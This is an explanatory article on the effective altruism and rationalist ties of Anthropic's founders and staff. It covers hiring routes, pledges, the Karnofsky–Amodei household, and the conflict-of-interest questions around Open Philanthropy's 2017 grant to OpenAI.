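# Effective Altruism Among Anthropic's Staff and the Company's Public Distancing from It

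## Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the founding of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it went public in November 2026 with more than 5,000 employees. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Many also came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from the movement. Critics call this a pretence, and leaders and critics often mean different things by "effective altruism".

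### Effective altruism and its organisations

EA took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* divides it into using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then acting on the answer. The page dates the name to 2012, while other histories date it to 2011.

The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists four principles. Scope sensitivity means taking seriously that some actions help a hundred times more than others. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to people because they live nearby or resemble the giver. A "scout mindset" means being ready to follow the evidence and change one's mind. The fourth principle is to acknowledge that money spent on one cause cannot go to another.

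For example, governments in rich countries will typically spend more than $1 million to save a life. Insecticide-treated bed nets in poor countries can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, roughly 180 times less. A donor who accepts impartiality has no reason to prefer the life that costs more to save, so the money should go to nets.

Effective altruists choose between whole problems in a similar way, looking for ones that are large, tractable and neglected. American pet shelters receive around $5 billion a year and advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million, although about 1,400 times as many animals pass through factory farms as through shelters. The comparison can be disputed, since shelters serve towns as well as animals, but it shows how the method leads people to causes that others find odd.

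Five organisations recur throughout the story:

- GiveWell evaluates charities. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded it in 2007. More than 150,000 donors have used its research to give over $2 billion.
- Giving What We Can, which began in Oxford in 2009 with 23 members, asks people to promise publicly at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It has about 11,500 members in 2026.
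- 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, gives career advice. It dates from 2011 and now steers people mainly towards work on AI.
- Open Philanthropy makes grants. It grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Karnofsky helped to run it until 2023, and it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism supports local groups and runs conferences.

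None of these bodies keeps a list of effective altruists, because the movement has no formal membership. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the principles as a participant, however much they give. At a conference in New York in October 2026, one attendee called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some people who give heavily to EA charities decline the label, since calling oneself an effective altruist can sound like calling oneself a good person. Refusing the label is therefore weak evidence about someone's beliefs or giving, and was so even before the label became an embarrassment.

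### The rationalist community

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, launched in 2009 as an offshoot of an older group blog. He filled it with long essays on probability, bias and self-deception. Its readers wanted to hold true beliefs and to get better at reaching their goals, whatever those were. Many of them settled in the San Francisco Bay Area, some in shared houses. The community's institutions there include the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk.

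Rationalists are mainly concerned with how to think well, whereas effective altruists start from the question of how to help. A rationalist can consistently give nothing to charity, and many effective altruists work on malaria or the caging of hens and have never visited LessWrong. The two groups still share readers, houses, donors and a preference for quantitative arguments, and many people in the Bay Area belong to both. Outsiders often use the names interchangeably, which makes it harder to establish who worked where and why.

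### Why both came to fear advanced AI

Yudkowsky began worrying about AI before effective altruists did, and he came to it by thinking about machines rather than charity. He argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and that being intelligent does not make a system's goals kind. In his view, a machine far more capable than its makers would pursue whatever goal its training had left in it, and few possible goals leave much room for human beings. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought a version of this argument to a wide audience in his bestseller *Superintelligence*.

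Effective altruists adopted that argument and assessed it by their own criteria of scale, tractability and neglectedness. *Effective altruism in depth* starts with the leading labs' stated goal of building AI that matches or exceeds people at every task. Expert surveys and various arguments suggest this is more likely than not within the century, and many forecasters expect it within a decade. Under standard economic models, technological progress could then speed up dramatically, with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. This could bring abundance, but it could also give a tiny elite extreme power, or people could lose control of the systems and have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs.

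Such a loss would also affect every later generation, which matters greatly to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The problem also looked neglected. According to the introduction, a few thousand researchers worked on alignment, the task of making AI systems further human values, while hundreds of thousands and perhaps millions worked on making the systems more powerful.

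The argument does not need its longtermist step, which critics of EA often attack, because if human-level AI arrives within a decade, most of the people at risk are already alive. The argument is weaker on tractability. A huge and neglected problem is a poor use of money if nobody knows how to make progress on it, and the introduction lists research institutes, lab teams and agendas but does not show that they have reduced the danger.

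Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, recalled that he at first found EA's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but later came to agree with it. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

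### The break with OpenAI

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group that left OpenAI at the end of 2020, which is probably why an earlier Fortune profile gives that year for Anthropic's founding. Dario had been vice president of research at OpenAI and led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. According to the profile, the founders left in part because they thought OpenAI put too much weight on commercial products and too little on safety. Several former employees told Nolan that the group did not trust OpenAI's leadership with such a powerful technology.

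The Amodeis' own accounts fit this. Business Today (2026) reported that Dario told Bloomberg there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Daniela prefers to describe the founders as "running towards something versus running away from something".

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal gave a less flattering history in an article that To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and found years of fighting over power and credit, as well as worries about safety. Dario Amodei refused to let Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, work on the language-model project. He was angry to learn that Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, would meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman came to his house in late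 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies with "public-good" companies and said the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a technology may be catastrophic, who runs the laboratory is a question of both safety and rank, and the people in such a dispute probably cannot separate the two themselves.

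Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the founders' plan. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety research needs an institution that builds such models and puts safety first. It also acknowledges that safety-minded researchers who follow this plan may speed up the deployment of the technology they fear. Effective altruists and rationalists have argued ever since about whether the benefits justify that risk.

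### Two Novembers that made the label costly

In early 2022 an association with EA was, for a technology company, harmless and faintly flattering. Two events changed that.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance in order to give the proceeds away, and had become the best-known effective altruist in the world and one of the movement's largest funders. FTX had passed billions of dollars of its customers' deposits to his trading firm, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. (FTX had also bought a large stake in Anthropic.)

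The case also raised the question of whether a habit of weighing everything by its consequences had made it easier to gamble with other people's savings for a good cause. EA organisations reject the suggestion, and *Effective altruism in depth* states that the movement does not support "ends justify the means" reasoning. The case still severely damaged the movement's reputation. eNCA describes steady growth until 2022 and then several difficult years, from which Robinson believes the movement is now recovering.

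On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to EA. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had served on the board of a charity that housed several EA projects. Both lost their seats. Many in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a company worth about $80 billion because they feared its product.

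How much EA had to do with Altman's firing, if anything, remains disputed. Those who blame the movement can point to the two directors and to a research paper Toner had co-written a few weeks earlier, which compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to press reports at the time, the board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman, and he declined.

But the evidence for an EA coup is thin. Toner has since said that the issue was honesty, and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. According to OpenAI's own summary, a law firm that reviewed the episode attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. The board had six members, so the two directors with EA links could not have removed anyone without Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, neither of whom came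 from the movement. The story of a coup was still very persuasive, and it gave any AI company with EA connections a reason to play them down.

### Four meanings of "an EA company"

The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company employs many newly rich people who are open effective altruists, or are "hiding in plain sight", or are at least "EA-curious". Almost nothing could refute this, because an employee who denies being an effective altruist may be hiding it. Evaluating the charge requires splitting it into four claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

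*Identification* is the claim that many of Anthropic's staff call themselves effective altruists. Only their own words can settle it, such as public statements, profiles on EA websites or, best of all, an anonymous staff survey. Signing the Giving What We Can pledge is suggestive, though people can sign it without calling themselves effective altruists. Having worked at an EA charity is less so. The claim should also specify a date and the total number of staff, because thirty effective altruists would have dominated the company in its first year but would be less than 1% of 5,000 people. Since 2022, people have had reasons to keep quiet about being effective altruists, so silence and denial are both weaker evidence than they once were.

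*Ties* are the jobs, grants, investments, marriages, friendships and board seats that connect Anthropic's people and money to EA's. Tax filings, employment histories and share registers can prove a tie whether or not the person has ever used the words "effective altruist". Ties vary widely in strength. A talk at an EA conference in 2016 and marriage to someone who ran the movement's largest grantmaker are both ties, and a critic who simply counts them will make the two look alike. A tie shows that people had access and knew each other, but not that anyone used the access.

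Ideas that Anthropic shares with EA are hard to interpret as evidence of EA's influence. *Core views on AI safety* compares the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and warns of systems that surpass their makers, much as *Effective altruism in depth* does. But plenty of computer scientists with no link to EA hold the same views, and the Amodeis could have reached them by watching models improve. Better evidence would be an idea that few people outside EA hold, such as ranking causes by cost-effectiveness or giving great weight to people not yet born, together with a sign that it had changed a decision. Anthropic's legal purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", a phrase that could reflect longtermism or ordinary corporate drafting.

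The most serious charge is that Anthropic takes direction from the movement. Proving it would require showing that somebody followed instructions, that money came with conditions, or that directors voted on behalf of an outside body. One obstacle is that EA has no leader or spokesperson to give instructions, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, as eNCA notes.

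Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company is governed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other shareholder matters, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes. Outsiders could therefore direct Anthropic only through the trustees or the founders, and the claim that they do so depends on who those people are and whose wishes they have carried out.

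## How effective altruists and rationalists came to staff early Anthropic

When Anthropic's founders started hiring in 2021, they wanted people who could build and study very large neural networks and who believed these networks might one day cause a catastrophe. Many engineers had the skills, but far fewer people held the belief, and many of those who did had come to it through the same websites, charities and conferences. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only about 400 people in the world worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000.

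Effective altruists and rationalists were so common in this small group that a company hiring from it would have employed many of them even if no interviewer had mentioned either movement. So a high proportion of effective altruists among the early staff is poor evidence that the movement set out to place them there.

### The routes in

The most direct route to Anthropic was through OpenAI. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 lists five of Anthropic's seven founders among its 31 authors: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. It also lists Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and works on Claude's character. The other two founders are Daniela Amodei and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei also led several OpenAI teams on long-term safety research, including work on making AI systems interpretable and on building human values into future ones, according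 to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. Researchers on those teams had already chosen to work on safety before anyone asked them to leave for a new company.

Recruiting former OpenAI colleagues did not depend on effective altruism. Kaplan and McCandlish had been theoretical physicists and Clark a technology journalist, and people often follow a boss they trust when they lose faith in their company. But OpenAI's safety teams had attracted effective altruists, so hiring from OpenAI brought some of them to Anthropic.

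Friendship was a second, older route. In December 2012 GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and five others. Christiano and Steinhardt became well-known AI safety researchers. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, with Olah and two more colleagues, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the first papers to turn worries about advanced AI into experiments that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run. Some of this circle also shared a house. By the time Anthropic was founded, Amodei, its chief executive, had known several of the field's leading people for most of a decade, partly through GiveWell.

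80,000 Hours offered a way into Anthropic for people without personal connections. It has listed Anthropic's vacancies on its job board, whose readers have already decided to choose a career by how much good it does. It also interviewed future Anthropic staff on its podcast, including Dario Amodei in 2017 and Clark and Askell in 2019, when all three worked at OpenAI. The listings do not show that anyone joined because of them, and a podcast interview is a weak connection. Still, a recommendation from 80,000 Hours would have reached just the people Anthropic wanted, at no cost to the company.

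Rationalists are harder to trace, because LessWrong has no public pledge and reading a website leaves no record. Employment histories help a little. Evan Hubinger, for example, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, before joining Anthropic. He now leads a team there that looks for flaws in the company's safety case, and he announced the team on LessWrong.

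The best-known recruits from Open Philanthropy arrived much later than the early staff. Fortune (2025) reported Holden Karnofsky's hiring in February 2025, and Carlsmith (2025) announced his move that November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

### Dario Amodei's $10,000

Dario Amodei was giving like an effective altruist before the movement had its name. *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, published on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, explains how he chose a charity for $10,000. He was then a graduate student in physics at Princeton and had donated toward work in poor countries since 2006. He came across GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog and called it the most useful resource he had found for deciding where to give.

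Amodei narrowed his choice to two health charities with GiveWell's highest rating. VillageReach improved the supply of vaccines for children, and Stop TB gave governments money for tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB prevented a death for somewhere between $150 and $750, so the two looked about equal. But Stop TB mainly treated adults, and Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, because adults have deeper experiences and deeper connections with other people. By his values, Stop TB did two to three times as much good per dollar.

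But he cared more about what could go wrong between the donation and the patient. He assumed that complicated projects fail unless somebody manages them carefully, and he looked for a charity with few steps that could fail. He could list the steps for VillageReach. The vaccines had to reach the clinic and stay cold, and staff had to inject them safely. The charity also needed a plan for extra money and a way to check that vaccination rates rose. VillageReach tracked deliveries by phone and compared its results with controls, though Amodei noticed that nobody systematically checked whether staff gave the injections correctly.

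Stop TB gave drugs to governments, which then had to manage similar logistics as well as diagnosis and repeated treatment. Mistakes could produce drug-resistant strains. Amodei could not see that whole process, which left him "very suspicious" of its results.

Amodei was almost indifferent between the two charities, since one was ahead on cost and the other on execution. He chose VillageReach because of the effect his gift might have on other charities. VillageReach was small enough for GiveWell's donors to change its fortunes, and he hoped that other organisations would notice and take more care over their own results. He gave it the full $10,000, which at $545 a life would save about 18 children, though he hoped for 20.

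Shultz, drawing on a New York Times investigation, says Amodei first leaned towards the tuberculosis charity and later changed his mind. The post doesn't describe a reversal. It compares adults with infants as one step in an argument that ends by favouring the vaccines. Shultz also objects to putting numbers on lives at all, calling it "unbecoming, alienating behavior". Many people would agree, and Amodei conceded that the exercise can seem calculating. But a donor choosing between two charities for a $10,000 gift has to favour one group of patients over another, whether or not they write down their reasons.

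Readers argued about the same passage in June 2010. One told Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, that he was obviously not a parent. Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, replied that many people share Amodei's preference, and cited a 1985 Institute of Medicine committee that judged a death at 20 to be about twice as bad as an infant's. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, disagreed, arguing that a child who survives will live through all the years an adult has left, and more.

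The post is much stronger evidence of EA influence than a shared fear of AI. Few donors in 2010 compared charities by cost per death averted, and here the comparison helped decide where money went. But the post concerns one student's giving, eleven years before Anthropic was founded, and it does not discuss AI. Amodei also overrode his own cost-effectiveness figure because he doubted its assumptions, which does not fit the stereotype of the effective altruist who trusts a spreadsheet over everything else.

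### The pledge list

Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* numbers its 11,588 lifetime members, starting with those who joined in November 2009. Ord is second. The philosophers William MacAskill and Peter Singer are among the first eighteen, as is Benjamin Todd, who later co-founded 80,000 Hours. Effective altruists who have cited the list put Dario Amodei at number 43 and Amanda Askell at number 67, both within the first 1% of members.

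Keeping the pledge costs far more than attending a conference, and so few people had signed at that stage that the early members were close to the movement's beginnings. But until late 2014 the pledge covered only poverty in the developing world, and people with such low numbers almost certainly signed before then. The two signatures are therefore evidence of a commitment to the global poor, but not of concern about AI at the time. Askell later told Wired that EA was not a theme of the company, and a pledge made more than a decade earlier does not contradict that.

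There is less evidence about the other founders. Shultz, a critic, relays the Times' report that some of them showed a strong interest in effective altruism while living together in San Francisco. His summary of a newspaper's account of old conversations deserves less weight than Amodei's own post. A founder's absence from the pledge list doesn't show that they never took the pledge, because some members are listed anonymously or not at all, as Giving What We Can's *Our Community* acknowledges.

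### An office of about forty

Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic from late 2022, describes the results of this hiring in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), which covers October 2022 to May 2023. He wrote it from memory, paraphrases conversations, and warns that his experience does not represent the company as a whole.

Vendrov was choosing between Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team, where he would have worked with a friend. The two companies were recruiting from the same group of people. A relaxed talk after lunch with one of Anthropic's co-founders about how to make AI go well won him over. The recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and added that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov agreed, though he could not quite tell whether the job depended on his answer.

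Few technology companies would ask a new recruit that question. It probably appealed to people who already meant to give most of their money away and may have put off some who did not. A company can select for something close to effective altruism in this way without using the term.

On his first day, Vendrov found about forty people on two cramped floors in San Francisco's financial district. At lunch one day, somebody remarked that everyone was there because of x-risk (existential risk, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover). A teammate of Vendrov's disagreed, saying that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The company once brought in a sushi chef for the evening, and a co-founder complained the next day that this set the wrong tone and that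 he would have preferred rice and beans.

The lunch story suggests that fear of extinction was a common motive at early Anthropic but not a universal one. The first speaker assumed that colleagues shared it, which would be strange in most offices, yet even among forty people somebody did not and was willing to say so. The exchange was also about AI risk, and a person can fear extinction without any interest in bed nets or the pledge. Vendrov soon grew unhappy because much of the work was finding profitable uses for the models, such as automating customer support, to pay for larger models and more research.

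### How many effective altruists work there

Nolan says "most" early staff came from AI safety and "many" from effective altruism, but gives no figures. "Many" could mean ten or thirty people in an office of forty. The difference between "most" and "many" still matters, because critics often treat the two groups as one.

The most useful testimony comes from an Anthropic employee who joined an online discussion among effective altruists in 2025. The employee, who identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do, considered Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations. The employee claimed no special insight into the founders' beliefs.

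This description is credible partly because it contradicts both the suggestion that Anthropic has little to do with the movement and the picture of an EA organisation that happens to sell software. It also comes from someone who was willing to identify as an effective altruist when the label had become damaging. But "flavour" describes the company's culture, not how many of its staff are effective altruists. Effective altruists tend to befriend one another, so they may overestimate how common they are, while colleagues who have kept quiet about their views since the FTX scandal would lead them to underestimate it. Neither Nolan nor the employee relies on a staff survey, so any percentage based on their accounts would be a guess.

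As a company grows, its number of effective altruists can rise while their share of the staff falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a young company has 80 employees, 40 of whom are effective altruists, and some years later has 5,000 employees, 500 of whom are effective altruists. There are now more than twelve times as many of them, but their share has fallen from 50% to 10%. A critic who says that Anthropic employs more effective altruists than ever and an executive who says that they are a shrinking minority could therefore both be right.

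The effective altruism movement is small enough that its share of Anthropic's staff very likely fell as the company grew. If half of Anthropic's more than 5,000 staff were effective altruists, they would number over 2,500. That is more than a fifth of the number of people, across 122 countries and all professions, who have taken the full Giving What We Can pledge and are still on its records. Many effective altruists never sign the pledge, so the number of signers doesn't strictly limit how many Anthropic could employ. Still, it would be close to impossible for a company of thousands to match a share that was easy to reach in an office of forty.

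Effective altruists can become a smaller share of staff without losing a proportional amount of influence. People who joined in the first two years have had longer to be promoted, and they received their stock when the company was worth far less. In the invented example, the original 40 might include half the department heads and own more stock than the next thousand recruits. Headcount is a good guide to what an ordinary lunch conversation is like, but the effective altruists' seniority and shareholdings matter more for who makes the decisions and whose donations will be large.

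### Money, mission and the newer hires

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Dario Amodei had begun to worry about why people were joining Anthropic. The reports originated with Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), published on 3 August. The article is mostly about researchers moving between companies, but one sentence, attributed to a single unnamed source, states that Amodei had expressed concern about new talent coming for the money rather than the mission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*, that sentence led to the wider story within hours, as people online pointed out that Anthropic also paid the most.

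Three weeks later, Mills (2026) repeated the claim for the same outlet in *Scoop*, again citing an unnamed source and linking to the first article. Both reports may rely on the same person, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations.

According to Mills, every candidate has a culture interview with an Anthropic employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, and a former employee said that interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script. Two former employees said that the question about shares was not originally part of the process, although posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were hearing it by 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held a culture interview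 "since day one". These accounts are consistent if the interview is old and the question about shares is newer.

If so, the change is a sign of dilution. In Vendrov's office, somebody could assume over lunch that colleagues had come because of the danger, but by 2025 interviewers were testing for a similar commitment. Candidates can learn the right answer, which weakens the test. One wrote on Blind about admitting to an interviewer that they wouldn't want the stock to become worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Mills also cites a Bloomberg report that some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

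Amodei had sounded more confident a year earlier, when Meta was offering some AI researchers as much as $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported in August that he was proud of employees who had refused, and that he accused Meta of "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely alignment with the mission. According to the same article, Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. DeepMind belongs to one of the world's biggest advertising companies and kept nearly as many of its hires as Anthropic, so high retention does not require a workforce that believes in a mission. Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, since their shares were rising quickly.

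None of these reports mentions effective altruism. They refer to "the mission", which Anthropic defines as making sure the world gets safely through the arrival of powerful AI, and an employee can care about that without knowing about effective altruism. Hiring many people drawn by the money would lower the share of both effective altruists and other people committed to the mission.

The stock market listing in November 2026 turned hundreds of employees into millionaires and made the problem worse. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei wants recruits to care about more than money. He now asks them to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic, because he thinks a rival who hears the same reason five times "gets really sick of it".

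## Household and family ties to Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky was Dario Amodei's friend, then his housemate, and then his brother-in-law before joining Anthropic in 2025. For much of that time he also ran Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. Critics cite this tie between the movement and the company more often than any other. It is well documented, partly because Open Philanthropy described it in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Amodei then worked.

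### From GiveWell to a shared house

Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky met through GiveWell. A November 2026 New York Times investigation, published in Portuguese by Estadão as *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, describes Amodei as a graduate student immersed in GiveWell's online forums. By 2010 he was writing for its blog, and Karnofsky was defending him in the comments.

Two years later Amodei read a draft of Karnofsky's LessWrong essay explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals for an AI would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He also compared some of its work to designing Facebook before computers existed. He thanked Amodei for reading the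 draft, but added that his reviewers did not necessarily agree with him. 虎嗅网's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a Chinese polemic that likens the rationalists to an occult sect in old Vienna, mentions the acknowledgement. It also says that Amodei informally advised GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, but offers no evidence for the advisory role.

The dates suggest that Amodei did not get his fear of AI from his friends in effective altruism. Colin Heckman, a school friend, told the Times that one evening in 2007 Amodei was already obsessed with the subject after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and was saying that people had to build AI the right way or they were finished. Heckman was recalling a conversation from nearly twenty years earlier, so the wording may be off. But if he is roughly right, Amodei was worried about AI at least five years before Karnofsky, who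 began to worry about it only after his 2012 essay and made it a priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. If one of them got the idea from the other, Karnofsky may well have got it from Amodei.

Rationalist writing is a more likely early influence, since Amodei was also reading Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published before LessWrong, but the evidence shows only that he read it. According to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, Yudkowsky said that Amodei does not ask for or take his advice, and that he could not remember Amodei ever doing so.

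GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky and Amodei became housemates. The Wall Street Journal history in To Vima describes their best-documented home, a group house on Delano Avenue in 2016. Dario Amodei, then a Google researcher, lived there with his sister Daniela, a young executive at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Karnofsky. Paul Christiano was living with them by March 2017.

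It is less clear whether other future founders of Anthropic lived there. Shultz, relaying the Times, says some of them lived together in a San Francisco home. 凤凰网 says that Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah belonged to the same circle of friends and that several of the group shared a flat, but doesn't specify which ones. It adds that Amodei tutored Olah in mathematics. The Times says the five founders other than the Amodeis had moved in rationalist and effective altruist circles, though knowing people in those circles is little evidence of what each founder believed.

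Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had worked with Daniela at Stripe and often visited the house. In 2015 he tried to recruit Dario Amodei and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team, but both turned him down. Dario joined the following year, and 虎嗅网 says that his sister had recommended him to Brockman. Effective altruists filled the house, but its residents had other connections too, and the introduction that took Dario to OpenAI, and eventually to Anthropic, seems to have come through Daniela's work at Stripe.

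### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI has since said that the nonprofit received about $130 million in donations, which would make this grant nearly a quarter of the total.

The money came with a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the funding itself. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage.

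Under the heading "Relationship disclosures", the grant page lists several connections. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. In March 2017 the four people stood as follows:

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Role at Open Philanthropy | Personal connection |
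|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Incoming director | Executive director | Engaged to Daniela Amodei |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher | Technical adviser | Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher | Technical adviser | Karnofsky's housemate |
| Daniela Amodei | None until 2018 | None | Engaged to Karnofsky |

Open Philanthropy had good reason to seek technical advice from Amodei and Christiano, because few people in 2017 understood both machine learning and the arguments about catastrophic risk. But both men worked for OpenAI, which wanted funding from Open Philanthropy. According to the grant page, OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy then made its own proposal and discussed it with OpenAI's leaders, other laboratories and safety groups, and its technical advisers. It did not say whether those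 advisers included Amodei and Christiano.

This was a conflict of interest because Karnofsky had personal reasons to favour an organisation he was supposed to judge on its merits. It mattered even if he was not corrupt, since a person who eats dinner with two of a laboratory's researchers will probably think better of the laboratory than a stranger would, and will hear less from people who distrust it. OpenAI had no shares to give out in 2017, so his housemates could not get rich from the grant, but the grant did support the organisation that paid them.

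On the other hand, Open Philanthropy might well have made the grant even without Karnofsky's household ties. It believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wanted a say in how a leading laboratory handled the danger. DeepMind, the main alternative, belonged to Google and had no use for a charitable grant. Karnofsky's friendships also gave him knowledge that a more distant funder would have lacked, such as which of OpenAI's researchers took safety seriously. Outsiders cannot tell how much these ties biased his judgment and how much they informed it.

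Disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm for OpenAI, but it did not remove the conflict. The usual stronger remedy is recusal, in which the conflicted person leaves the decision to somebody else. Recusal would have been awkward here because much of the grant's purpose was to put Karnofsky on the board. Open Philanthropy could have put a colleague without housemates at OpenAI on the board instead, but that person would have had less authority and perhaps less knowledge.

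Effective altruists have argued about the 2017 grant ever since. One critic on the movement's forum conceded that the decision might have been perfectly principled, but thought such arrangements damage trust in effective altruist institutions. The critic argued that funders should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that outsiders don't have to judge how suspicious each case is. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy later changed its policy on publishing relationships, so a similar conflict might not appear on a grant page today. If so, the 2017 grant looks worse than later ones partly because Open Philanthropy disclosed more about it.

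### The wedding page and the years on OpenAI's board

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the couple had lived with Dario during their engagement. A page about the wedding's themes on their wedding website described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism".

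The wedding page is better evidence of Daniela Amodei's views than her marriage to an effective altruist, which does not by itself show that she shares her husband's beliefs. The page includes a claim about both spouses, and it dates from 2017, when neither had a commercial reason to exaggerate or downplay their interest in the movement.

Still, the couple wrote it together for their guests, and it expresses enthusiasm for effective altruism, which is weaker than calling oneself an effective altruist. It shows that she knew what effective altruism was and liked it in 2017, but not what she thought eight years later, when she told Wired that she did not identify with the term.

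Press accounts also often mention Amanda Askell's marriage to William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. The marriage ended before Anthropic existed.

Karnofsky's position on OpenAI's board became more awkward after the wedding. Daniela Amodei joined the company in 2018, and she and her brother Dario both became vice presidents. As a director, Karnofsky was helping to supervise his wife and his brother-in-law. The 2017 disclosure could not have covered this, since Dario was then a researcher and Daniela worked elsewhere.

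The conflict was sharpest in late 2020, when Dario Amodei demanded to report directly to the board. If Altman had agreed, Amodei would have reported to a board that included Karnofsky, his sister's husband. Colleagues on the other side of the quarrel had an obvious reason to distrust the proposal, whatever Karnofsky thought of it.

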